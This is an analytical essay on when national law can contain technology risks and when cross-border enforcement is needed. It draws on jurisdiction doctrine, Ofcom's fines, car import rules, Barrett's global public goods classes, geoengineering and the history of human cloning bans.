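# Which technology risks can be contained by national law and which need cross-border enforcement

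## What it means for one country to contain a risk

A government can try to contain a dangerous technology by passing and enforcing its own laws, or by joining other governments in rules that apply across borders. Human cloning is the standard case of the domestic route. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning (creating a child who is a genetic copy of an existing or dead person), yet no binding world treaty forbids it, and nobody has produced credible evidence that a cloned child exists. Nuclear weapons are controlled across borders, through treaties, inspectors and sanctions, and only a handful of states have them. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which states share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology and accept a mechanism to ensure that nobody uses it for anything else.

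Whether one country's law can protect its people regardless of what other countries do seems to matter more than how dangerous a technology is. Nuclear weapons are far more dangerous than cars, which explains part of the difference in how they are regulated. But road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and countries still regulate cars mostly by domestic law. How well a country can protect its people by its own law depends on how far its authority extends, in law and in practice.

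### Making a rule and enforcing it

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules. The word also refers to the territory or people subject to that authority. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007), an encyclopedia entry on international law, divides the authority into the powers to make rules, to try alleged breaches, and to impose consequences by force, such as taking away someone's liberty or property.

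A state needs some link to the conduct it wants to regulate. States most often invoke territory, which lets them regulate everyone and everything inside their borders. A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they are, and several states can prosecute their citizens at home for crimes committed abroad. When a foreigner in one country injures people in another, neither territory nor nationality gives the victims' state a link, but the effects doctrine lets it apply its law to conduct abroad that does harm at home. In the classic case, the *Lotus*, a French ship struck a Turkish one on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey was entitled to do so.

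Unlike a collision, which has its effects in one place, trade and speech can affect dozens of countries at once, and Oxman traces most of the quarrels over the doctrine to this. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service was mainly for American users. States also claim jurisdiction on narrower grounds. A state may act against foreigners who counterfeit its currency, some states prosecute people who injure their nationals abroad, and any state may try a few crimes such as piracy. Claims over conduct abroad were once exceptional, but the International Law Commission, in the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), called them increasingly common and attributed this largely to more travel and more multinational companies.

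A legislature can write a rule that applies to the whole world. Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act of 1997 more or less does this. It covers offences by anyone of any nationality in any place, as if they had happened in Malaysia, and is one of the examples in *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching page from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. But as Oxman explains, a state may not make arrests, seize property or perform any other governmental act in another state's territory without that state's consent, so Malaysia cannot send police to Brazil to arrest a hacker unless Brazil agrees.

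A country can usually enforce its law against an offender at home, even when the technology involved is abroad. British courts convicted two UK residents over racially inflammatory material on a website, even though the server was in the United States. Most of a law can go unenforced when the offender is abroad. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine online services that fail in their duties to protect UK users, including services with no presence in the country. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in all. Two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

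If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it has to track down people and property abroad and hope a court there will recognise a British judgment. Some firms have deliberately incorporated where the company register reveals little. The 2% figure probably understates what Ofcom can do, because Ofcom began with small, risky services, mostly overseas, and Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily.

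The American forum 4chan faces £520,000 of these penalties, over age checks, its assessment of illegal content and its terms of service. Together with another forum, Kiwi Farms, it sued in Washington to block Ofcom's enforcement. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign state, has immunity (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The ruling does not make 4chan pay. Three weeks later, Ofcom had collected a total from all providers equal to about a quarter of 4chan's bill.

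### Containment, tested on cars

A country contains a risk when its own laws keep the risk to its people at a level it accepts, whatever other countries do. Cross-border enforcement means detecting, stopping or punishing conduct in another country's territory, either with that country's help or by putting pressure on it. A country that can contain a risk does not need cross-border enforcement for it.

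Car safety is a clear example of containment. According to NHTSA's *Importation and Certification FAQs*, from the US road safety regulator, a vehicle less than 25 years old may be permanently imported only if its maker built and certified it to US safety standards or the regulator finds it eligible. The underlying regulation, eCFR's *Importation of Vehicles and Equipment* (1989), is meant to ensure that permanently imported vehicles either meet the standards or are modified to meet them. A foreign manufacturer that wants to sell in the United States must also name a US resident to receive legal papers on its behalf, so that American courts have someone to deal with.

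If every other country abolished its crash standards tomorrow, American roads would stay about as safe as they are now. A car is a large object that arrives through a port, where officials can inspect it, and its manufacturer wants American customers. Many countries share vehicle standards through agreements, which ease trade, but an importing country can protect its own people without them.

The definition requires a level of risk that the state accepts, which need not be zero. The American rule exempts temporary imports and cars over 25 years old, so some cars on American roads do not meet the standards. It also does not protect Americans who hire unsafe cars abroad. Containment has to be judged separately for each risk, since one technology can carry several. A country that keeps out cars that crumple in a crash is still exposed to the warming caused by exhaust from cars in other countries.

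By this test, Britain can contain much of a risk at home even if it fails to punish a company abroad that hasn't paid Ofcom's fines. Griffiths mentions services that have come out of breach by blocking users in the UK. Such a site may never pay its fine, but most people in Britain can no longer reach it, and the Act was meant to protect people in Britain. Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a site's British income or block the site, although at present only while the breach continues.

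### Three ways national law falls short

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems that countries find harder to handle without strong international coordination. Three of them are reasons a national law may not be enough, and they apply well beyond AI.

Sometimes a technology harms people in other countries who had no part in the decisions that led to the harm. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a paper on liability for AI, gives examples that range from small to catastrophic. An Australian mayor considered suing the American company OpenAI after its chatbot ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. A firm in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model whose learned parameters anyone can download. If the chatbot gives bad health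 advice, local courts have jurisdiction over the firm, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. National law can deal with both of these cases to some extent. It can do far less about Tran's extreme cases, such as an AI system that starts or escalates a military conflict, where the damage would be more than any single state could regulate or repair.

Under international law, states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control do not harm other states. But in most fields, Chesterman explains, a state meets this duty by exercising due diligence, and the care required depends on the activity, the science of the time and the state's capabilities. If a state has taken that much care and a rogue actor on its soil still causes a disaster, the state owes the countries in danger little more than a warning.

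National restrictions sometimes lead to regulatory arbitrage, in which an activity is moved to a country with looser rules. Chesterman, for example, says in a footnote that American restrictions on stem cell research in 2001 "merely drove research elsewhere", but he gives no figures. Whether such a move defeats the law depends on the law's purpose. If legislators wanted to keep a hazardous process away from the country's own people, driving it abroad may fully achieve that. If they thought the research was wrong wherever it happened, or if its products can come back and do harm at home, they have gained little.

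Sometimes a state cannot enforce its rules even within its own borders. A country with car safety standards but no inspectors at its ports is hardly better off than one without standards. Bengio and colleagues mention that governance capacity is uneven across countries. Tran sees the same unevenness in compensation for AI harms that cross borders. Courts and institutions are much stronger in some states than in others, which makes it harder for private insurance to work. Tran adds that relying on weak insurance markets could make access to compensation more unequal.

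These problems need different remedies. When harm comes from abroad, the country where it starts needs to restrain it. If the problem is relocation, countries can bring their rules closer together, or a state can prosecute its own nationals for what they do elsewhere. A state that lacks inspectors, laboratories or competent courts may need money and training from other countries, and a treaty that adds another prohibition would not help.

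### Agreements and cross-border enforcement

A risk can need an international agreement without needing cross-border enforcement, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two.

Many international agreements work by requiring each state to act at home. Under Article 22(1) of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, each party must establish jurisdiction over the listed offences when they are committed in its territory. The UN convention against torture goes further by requiring a state that finds a suspect on its territory to either prosecute or extradite. Of the two, only extradition involves cross-border enforcement, because it helps another state enforce its own law.

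Countries sometimes enforce their laws across borders without an agreement, which tends to cause friction. The United States has tried to control what American companies' foreign subsidiaries export to third countries. Other governments protested, as Oxman recounts, and some passed blocking statutes in response to American claims of this sort. These statutes forbid their nationals to co-operate in enforcing foreign laws.

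Countries can also adopt similar rules without a treaty. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California and drew up safety guidelines for gene-splicing, then a new technique. According to Chesterman, many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or conditions of research funding. He doubts that AI researchers could repeat this. Almost all the biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers in the field could fit in one meeting, whereas AI developers are numerous, varied and competing with each other. The bans on reproductive cloning resemble Asilomar more than the nuclear regime, because many countries adopted much the same rule and each enforces its own.

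### What going international costs

International agreements have drawbacks, so a government has reason not to seek one for every risk. Bengio and colleagues name the main ones. International coordination constrains national sovereignty, can involve drawn-out negotiations between countries with different priorities and values, and leaves less room for regulatory experiments and for fitting rules to local conditions.

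The delays can be very long, even when no country has to give up a weapon or a profitable industry. In 1992 the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which drafts treaties on cross-border legal disputes, began work on a worldwide convention on jurisdiction and the enforcement of court judgments in civil and commercial cases. Countries disagreed over which courts should have jurisdiction, which judgments should count and what to do about new technologies. The convention they produced in 2005 covered only cases where the parties had chosen their court in advance. A broader treaty on judgments followed in 2019.

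Negotiation also tends to weaken the rules. States are mostly free to do what they have not agreed to give up, so the text is usually limited to what the most reluctant will sign. Chesterman regards this as necessary to have any members at all: "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." A common rule also reduces experimentation, a less obvious loss that may matter as much for a new technology, when nobody yet knows which rules work. Twenty countries that try different rules can compare results and copy the best, but if they all agree to one rule too early and it turns out to be a bad one, they have to renegotiate to get rid of it.

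Bengio and colleagues make no recommendation and leave open where coordination is necessary. Chesterman thinks comprehensive global regulation of AI is unrealistic and probably undesirable. He would keep international rules for a few red lines, meaning activities that violate fundamental norms or seriously threaten other countries. Considering only the burden of international agreements, that seems the right starting point for other technologies too. Countries would use national law by default and negotiate an agreement only where national law fails.

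Whether one country can contain a risk depends largely on three factors. A technology's threat profile is what harm it can do, to whom, how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. Actor access is how many people, firms or states can carry out the dangerous act, and what they need for it. Enforcement capacity is a state's practical ability to find violations and compel compliance.

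## Where the harm falls and how one country's failure affects others

A technology's threat profile should also include how fast the harm spreads, because a government needs time to respond. A country can defend itself much better against a danger that has to come through its ports than against one carried by the wind or by infected travellers.

### A pacemaker, a reactor and a pathogen

A faulty pacemaker hurts only the patients who have one. The harm spreads no faster than surgeons implant the device, and a regulator can stop it with a recall and an import ban. Injuries may well be permanent, and some patients may die before anyone spots the fault, but a country with a competent regulator can handle pacemakers as it handles cars.

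An accident at a nuclear reactor near a border also hurts people in the next country, who had no say in how the operator ran it. Fallout can arrive within hours. It is usually heaviest near the reactor, but after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 it reached much of Europe. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants, takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The neighbouring government can hand out iodine tablets, test food and plan evacuations, but it cannot order safer equipment for the reactor, so it has to reach an agreement with the country that can.

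An agreement between two countries is easier to sustain than one among many. The economist Scott Barrett explains why in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), using the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. Each would like the other to do all the cleaning, but each can threaten to resume polluting if the other does. The threat is believable because a country whose partner has stopped cleaning is better off stopping too. When many countries share a benefit, those that carry out such a threat may only hurt themselves, so a country that drops out can expect the rest to keep cooperating. The reactor case is harder if only one of the two countries has reactors, because its neighbour has no pollution of its own to bargain with and may have to pay for the safer equipment.

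An engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory could hurt anyone, and it multiplies as it spreads. When SARS, then a new respiratory disease, broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and it later spread around the world within weeks. Barrett points out that this secrecy broke no international rule, because the health regulations of the time, which governments have since revised, required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Nobody can undo the release of a virus. The world did eradicate smallpox, but that took a campaign of about ten years, even though a vaccine already existed and the virus had no animal host.

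Most of the harm from such an escape would fall on people in other countries. This is an externality, and a government has little reason to pay to prevent it. Suppose a release would cost each of 190 countries $1 billion, and better laboratory safety in one of them would cut the chance of a release by one percentage point. The improvement is worth $1.9 billion to the world but only $10 million to the country that pays for it. If it costs $100 million, a government that counts only its own people's losses will not pay for it. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism for this reason, and also because none can rely on the others to stop an attack. They are likely to spend more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

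### Barrett's five classes

Economists call safety from a global epidemic a public good because one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude others from it. In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues call the reverse "bads", such as contagious diseases and financial crises whose harm crosses borders. Within a country, the state can make people pay for a public good through taxes, or order factories to stop polluting. No world government can compel states in the same way, so each can hope to benefit while others pay, which economists call free-riding.

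How serious the free-riding is depends on whose effort the supply of the good depends on. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) divides global public goods into five classes on this basis. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces the book's summary table, which covers how hard it is to enforce an agreement on each good and what its supply depends on, which largely determines who has to act.

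| Class | Supply depends on | Example | Who has to act | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable country or coalition | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | Every country | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Countries that make up most of the total | Yes |
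| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | A ban on nuclear tests | Every country able to do it | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | Enough countries to make the standard worthwhile | No |

Coordination is the easiest class because a country that departs from the common standard mainly inconveniences itself. Gibraltar in 1929 and Sweden in 1967 voluntarily switched to driving on the right to reduce accidents in traffic with their neighbours. Barrett also puts car standards in this class.

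Mutual restraint is much harder, although it may involve fewer countries. A ban on nuclear tests depends on the states that could build a bomb, and it makes little difference whether other countries sign. But the states that could build one are also those with something to gain by testing.

One technology can fall into several classes. For an engineered pathogen, preventing a release depends on every country with a suitable laboratory, while a single country could invent the vaccine. Grace makes a similar division for "friendly AI", meaning AI far beyond human ability that is safe and benefits everyone. Working out how to make such AI safe is a single best effort, since one country's solution could serve all. Stopping governments from keeping the benefits for themselves takes mutual restraint. Grace assumes that governments lead the development, but acknowledges that companies were leading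 it in 2016.

### What one country's success or failure is worth

On an island with sea dykes, the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected, so raising any other dyke wastes money. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* uses this example, which Jack Hirshleifer gave in 1983, to introduce weakest-link public goods.

Each country's precautions against releasing dangerous pathogens reduce the global risk only slightly. Suppose each of 190 states has a 99% chance of preventing a release over the next decade. What this requires of a state depends partly on how many laboratories it oversees. The chance that no state fails is the product of their separate chances, 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. A country that made its own laboratories perfectly safe would raise that by 0.15 percentage points. For a 90% chance of a decade without a release, every state would have to cut its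 own risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800.

The world's chance of preventing a release is the product of every state's chance, so it can never be higher than that of the least reliable state. If 189 states have a 99.9% chance of preventing a release and one has a 50% chance, the world's chance is about 41%. Perfect safety in the 189 states would raise it only to 50%, while bringing the unreliable state up to 99.9% would raise it to about 83%. A rich country that worries about pathogens may therefore get more protection by paying for laboratory safety abroad than by spending more at home.

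A release abroad need not become a disaster at home, because a country can also vaccinate, test and treat its people. But better public health only slows the spread of drug-resistant germs and does not keep them out. Barrett cites a 2002 World Health Organization document warning that no nation can protect itself from importing them through travel and trade, however well it contains resistance within its own borders.

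Smallpox shows that a weakest-link problem can be solved without forcing any country to act. The last country with a disease has a strong reason to eliminate it, because every country, itself included, can then stop vaccinating. By Barrett's account, the economics of smallpox were favourable enough that countries needed to coordinate but not to punish one another. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease. Other countries gave about $100 million in aid, and the benefits came to about $1.35 billion a year, which works out at $459 of benefit per dollar of aid. That ratio looks too generous, since poor countries bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders. Including their share lowers it to about 150 to 1. Despite this high return, voluntary contributions were "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed.

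The odds are much better when only one state needs to succeed. If any of three states can develop a remedy and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one of the three gives up, the chance is still 75%.

Barrett argues that a country will probably pay for a global public good alone if it would gain more from the good than the full cost. The United States met this condition for polio vaccines, which Americans developed for their own country and people around the world now use. No rich country meets it for many tropical diseases. If the cost is more than any one country would gain but less than all of them would gain together, they have to pool their money, as European states did for the CERN physics laboratory. A remedy also has to reach other countries. Everyone can benefit from the same vaccine design, but each dose goes to only one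 person. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists the fair distribution of COVID-19 vaccines among the things the world undersupplied.

Blomquist and colleagues think something similar to B₁ > C might hold for parts of AI safety. A few leading states could set and enforce standards mainly for their own benefit, which would also make the rest of the world safer. They add that without coordination, these states may also speed up a race, which would undo some of the safety benefit.

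Multiplying chances together is correct only if they are independent, meaning that one state's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Suppose all 190 states buy the same containment equipment with the same hidden flaw, so that either all of them have a release or none does. The chance of a decade without any release is then 99%, not 15%. But the average number of releases per decade is still 1.9, because one decade in a hundred has 190 of them. Strict rules can also push risky experiments into a laxer country. The strict country's success then makes a failure elsewhere more likely, and the world gains less than the formula implies.

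When states develop remedies, shared flaws only lower the chance of success. If the three states all choose the same vaccine design, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance of getting a working vaccine falls from 87.5% to 50%. They would do better to try different designs, even if some looked slightly less promising.

The harm from greenhouse gases, like that from chemicals that damage the ozone layer, depends on the world's total emissions, wherever they come from. A country with 15% of the world's emissions could cut the total by at most 15%, and only if it stopped emitting altogether. It cannot solve the problem alone, but it also cannot ruin everyone else's work by doing nothing, as the last country with smallpox could. The 15% also assumes that other countries do not react. Barrett describes how, when one group of countries cuts pollution, its industries' costs rise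 and some production moves to countries that have not made cuts. If a third of the country's emissions reappeared abroad, eliminating all of them would lower the world's total by only 10%. Countries still have reason to make some cuts alone, because the first ones cost very little.

### When one country can act on everyone

Some technologies reverse the free-riding problem, because one country can cheaply impose an effect on all the others. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examines solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, lowering the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Weitzman cites a 2012 estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this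 century would cost around $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford. A country whose harvests were failing in the heat might go ahead even if others feared damage to the ozone layer or changes in their rainfall.

A country could try to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If nobody can easily remove the particles, the country that wants the most of them sets the level for everyone, and every other country gets more than it wanted. Weitzman calls the country that sets the level a free driver.

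The model measures this harm by assigning each country a loss of λ for every unit above its preferred amount and 1 − λ for every unit below. Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that λ should be 3/4, which makes each unit too much three times as bad as each unit too little. Take five countries with equal populations that would choose 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of geoengineering. With no rules, the country that wants the most imposes 10 units, and the losses total 25.5. Losses are lowest at 1 unit, where they total 3.75. A complete ban would be almost as good, with losses of 4.

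Weitzman proves that if every country has the same λ, a simple vote finds the best level. Any increase needs at least three-quarters of the votes, and any decrease needs only a quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to raise the level from 0 units to 1, which is enough, but only three would vote to raise it from 1 to 2. Weitzman admits the proposal is almost surely naive, since states have rarely agreed to be bound by an international vote.

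The free driver's power depends on two assumptions. The first is that other countries cannot cheaply cancel the cooling. If they could, no country could set the level of cooling, and the model would have no definite outcome. The second is that other countries do not intervene, since Weitzman says only that a determined country could go ahead "if unopposed". The cooling from Pinatubo faded within about two years, so a country would probably have to keep its aircraft flying for as long as it wanted the effect. That would give others plenty of time to respond with sanctions or force, which would be cross-border enforcement. A domestic ban on geoengineering would not protect a country from someone else's programme.

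Barrett lists geoengineering as a single best effort, alongside asteroid defence, because one country is enough for either. Every country wants an asteroid to miss, but some may fear the side effects of geoengineering. If three states could each cool the planet and each has a 50% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is again 87.5%. For a country that fears the side effects, this is the chance of harm, and it rises as more countries become able to act.

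### Wrongs against humanity as a whole

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that cloning a child and making genetic changes that descendants would inherit concern everyone, even though a cloned child born in one country would not make anyone ill in another. They reason that human rights rest on membership of a single species, which cloning and heritable changes could alter. International law already treats slavery and genocide as crimes against humanity because such acts concern the whole species and not only the victims. They conclude that no scientist, company or nation has the right to go ahead alone, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide.

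Annas and colleagues think that national bans are not enough because scientists and laboratories can move abroad. Their draft treaty would require each member state to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately modified embryo, and would not let states opt out of individual provisions. They also want to make both acts international crimes.

Part of the case against cloning is a prediction of physical harm. On this view, cloning would lead parents and scientists to try to engineer "better" children. If they succeeded, a new species or subspecies would emerge, its members might enslave or kill ordinary humans, and ordinary humans might attack first. If the prediction were right, cloning would create an enormous externality. But every step is speculative, and the danger comes from genetic engineering. Cloning alone would not produce a new kind of human, because a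 clone has the genes of somebody who already exists.

The moral part of the argument does not depend on any of this. It can be fitted into the economics by treating people's distress about wrongs abroad as a cross-border harm. Barrett does something like this for human rights, arguing that people who sympathise with the victims are injured too. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, calls the argument "deeply mistaken". If the harm to outsiders comes from knowing about a massacre, governments could prevent it by covering the massacre up, which might well be cheaper than stopping it. People also disagree about what is wrong. Those who regard female genital mutilation as a religious duty would see a ban as an evil, so the ban does not benefit everyone as clean air does.

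Anomaly accepts that most people oppose cloning a child and might see a worldwide ban as a benefit. But Anomaly objects when Barrett extends the argument to medical cloning and genetic enhancement, on which many people may have no informed opinion. What people want is a separate question from what a moral theory says they should want, and the idea of a public good is useful mainly because it does not require a moral theory.

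The objection seems right that distress abroad is not enough to justify a law. Otherwise, countries where most people abhor blasphemy could demand that every other country ban it. Anomaly concludes only that the case for acting against abuses must rest on something other than offence. For slavery and genocide, the obvious reason is that the victims need protection and their own state is often the one harming them. Annas and colleagues could likewise argue that cloned children need protection, since in animals of the time only 3 to 5% of cloning attempts led to a successful pregnancy, and a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. That is a strong reason to ban reproductive cloning while it remains so dangerous. But a state can protect children born on its territory through its own law, so the danger to them calls for outside help mainly where a state refuses to act.

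Their claim that all of humanity should decide is not about offence, and Anomaly's objection does not refute it. But they need to explain what other people lose when one clinic clones one child, and apart from predicting conflict between species, they say little more than that the meaning of being human would change. Governments may still accept the claim, which would make their task much harder. A government can keep cloning out of its own clinics by domestic law, but preventing the birth of a cloned child anywhere is a weakest-link problem, in which one permissive country is enough to defeat the effort.

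## Human cloning: national bans without a binding world treaty

Many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, and the United States has no federal ban. Yet Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, found no scientific evidence that anyone had cloned a child. If one permissive country were enough to defeat a worldwide ban, we would expect someone to have done so by now. This looks like a success for national law, but several other obstacles also held cloners back, and it is hard to tell how much the bans contributed.

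### Dolly and the first bans

News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, broke on 23 February 1997. According to Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, scientists removed the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from one sheep's egg and fused the egg with a cell from another sheep. A jolt of electricity started it dividing. After about 250 failures, one embryo grew into a healthy lamb in a surrogate's womb.

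Governments reacted quickly. Argentina prohibited research on human cloning by presidential decree on 7 March, less than two weeks later, according to a survey of national laws in UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008). Other countries already had laws on embryos, but some defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation, and the method used to make Dolly doesn't involve fertilisation. Britain's 1990 law had this gap. In 2001 Parliament passed a separate act that made cloning a human punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the country's highest court later held that the 1990 law also covered cloned embryos. Canada avoided the problem in 2004 by banning human clones made "by using any technique".

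The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which most European states belong, produced a binding ban on any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead (*Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, 1998). It binds only states that ratify both the protocol and its parent treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, counted 23 ratifications of the protocol among the organisation's 47 members. Britain and Germany had not signed even the parent treaty by November 2025 (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2025), but their absence matters less because both ban reproductive cloning at home. Neither treaty provides any sanction for a state that breaks it.

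### Why the United Nations could not agree

Cloning a baby and cloning an embryo for research involve the same steps until about the sixth day. To make a baby, a doctor has to transfer the embryo to a womb. For research, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then remove its stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. They hoped to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it would carry the patient's own DNA.

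In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to draw up a treaty against reproductive cloning only. Nearly every country agreed with the aim. But the Vatican, which regards embryos as human beings, proposed banning research cloning too, and the United States and Costa Rica took up its proposal. Langlois explains that some states feared a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning. American critics called laws that ban only reproductive cloning "clone-and-kill", because they let scientists create a cloned embryo but not implant it, so it can only be frozen or destroyed.

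Britain licensed research cloning and told the General Assembly in 2003 that it would never join a treaty banning it. Britain also had the world's second largest biotechnology industry, with nearly 400 companies, although a British official denied that economic interests had influenced its position. Singapore was building a research complex for some 2,000 scientists. These figures come from the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (2004), which also quotes a Danish diplomat, Heinrich Hahn, as saying "Time is on our side." His side could accept a deadlock because research would continue while the diplomats argued.

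Governments that wanted to ban all human cloning and those that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning each preferred no treaty to the other side's. They also lost little without one, since several of the countries best able to clone a human, including Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, had already outlawed reproductive cloning. Diplomats who favoured the narrower ban complained that many of the governments demanding a total ban had no cloning laws of their own.

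In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone debate on a cloning treaty for two years, but the Assembly shortened the delay to one. A year later the committee abandoned the treaty in favour of a non-binding declaration. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005, with 84 countries in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. Another 36 were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it.

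The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government can read this as a total ban or as allowing research cloning. South Africa, which abstained, said its regulated research cloning was consistent with the text because the research was meant to protect human life.

China, India and France voted against the declaration even though they opposed reproductive cloning. In the United Nations (2005) record of the debate, all three explain that they could not accept a text that might prohibit cloning for research. Norway had banned both kinds of cloning at home but still voted no because the declaration lacked consensus.

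UNESCO tried again in 2008. A working group of its bioethics committee, a body of independent experts, recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Some participants feared a repeat of the quarrel in New York, and in 2009 the group decided that a treaty would be premature. In 2010 it again recommended a treaty, or else a moratorium. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, recalls that one expert asked Germany and Brazil why a treaty was premature now if it had been timely in 2001. In 2011 the committee's chair refused to hold a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus, and UNESCO dropped the proposal. The experts called for a treaty once more in 2015. The committee of government representatives welcomed the idea, but by 2017 nobody had begun to draft one.

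Langlois blames the failure to agree on the format of the discussions as well as the subject. Requiring full consensus gave every member a veto, and the public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. The experts' main practical argument for a treaty was that developing countries without cloning laws needed something to base them on. Langlois suggests that governments could meet this need without a treaty by sharing model laws and holding workshops.

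### Counting the bans

Estimates of how many countries ban reproductive cloning vary. In 2004 UNESCO counted 21 countries with explicit bans and eight more that interpreted existing laws as bans. A 2007 United Nations University report put the number at more than 50, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page, gives about 46, less than a quarter of all countries. UNESCO's 2008 survey covers laws on either kind of cloning in 57 countries. It seems to be the most recent broad survey, so any current figure is a guess.

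The totals depend on what counts as a ban. UNESCO's survey leaves out guidelines, even where officials apply them like laws. It also leaves out general guarantees of human dignity, which a court might apply to cloning. Some bans carry no criminal penalty. *Variations and voids* (2004), a comparison of 30 countries, found none that expressly permitted reproductive cloning. In countries with no law on the subject, cloning a child was usually legal in theory, but the government would probably have responded quickly to an attempt.

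Congress has not banned human cloning, although some sources, including *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*, treat the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003 as American law. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. A bill against reproductive cloning alone lost in the House in 2007, by 204 votes to 213. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* attributes Congress's failure to pass a ban to the same dispute that divided the UN. Republicans generally wanted to ban all human cloning, while Democrats wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. As of about 2013, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on the subject.

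The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, filled some of the gap. In 1998 it declared that existing law required anyone cloning a human to get its permission, and that it would refuse because of unsolved safety problems. Greely reports that the FDA stopped a cloning laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, though The New Atlantis dismisses the declaration as a letter with no follow-up.

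### Clonaid and the other claims

The laboratory belonged to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. About three months after the news of Dolly, they had set up Clonaid to clone humans. When the FDA intervened, Clonaid moved its operations to the Bahamas, a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. On 27 December 2002 it announced that the first cloned baby, named Eve, had been born the day before. By 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children.

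Clonaid never produced evidence for these claims. A DNA test could have shown whether Eve had the same genes as the person she was supposedly cloned from, but Clonaid refused to allow independent testing, saying it wanted to protect the families' privacy.

Other would-be cloners were no more successful. Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced plans to clone humans but apparently never acted on them. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, each said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Zavos also claimed to have transferred cloned embryos to several women without any becoming pregnant. First Things' *Attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (2006) casts doubt on whether these were embryos, since an egg without a working nucleus can divide a few times when stimulated.

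### Did the bans work?

Law is probably not the only thing that has stopped people from cloning a child, since nobody appears to have succeeded even where it was legal. In 2004 the Center for Public Integrity counted more than 150 countries without a ban and thought that many of them had the scientists and equipment to try. But its only example was the United States, where the FDA had already intervened. Clonaid is better evidence, because it escaped the FDA by moving from West Virginia to the Bahamas and still never showed that it had cloned a child, so something other than the law must have stopped it there.

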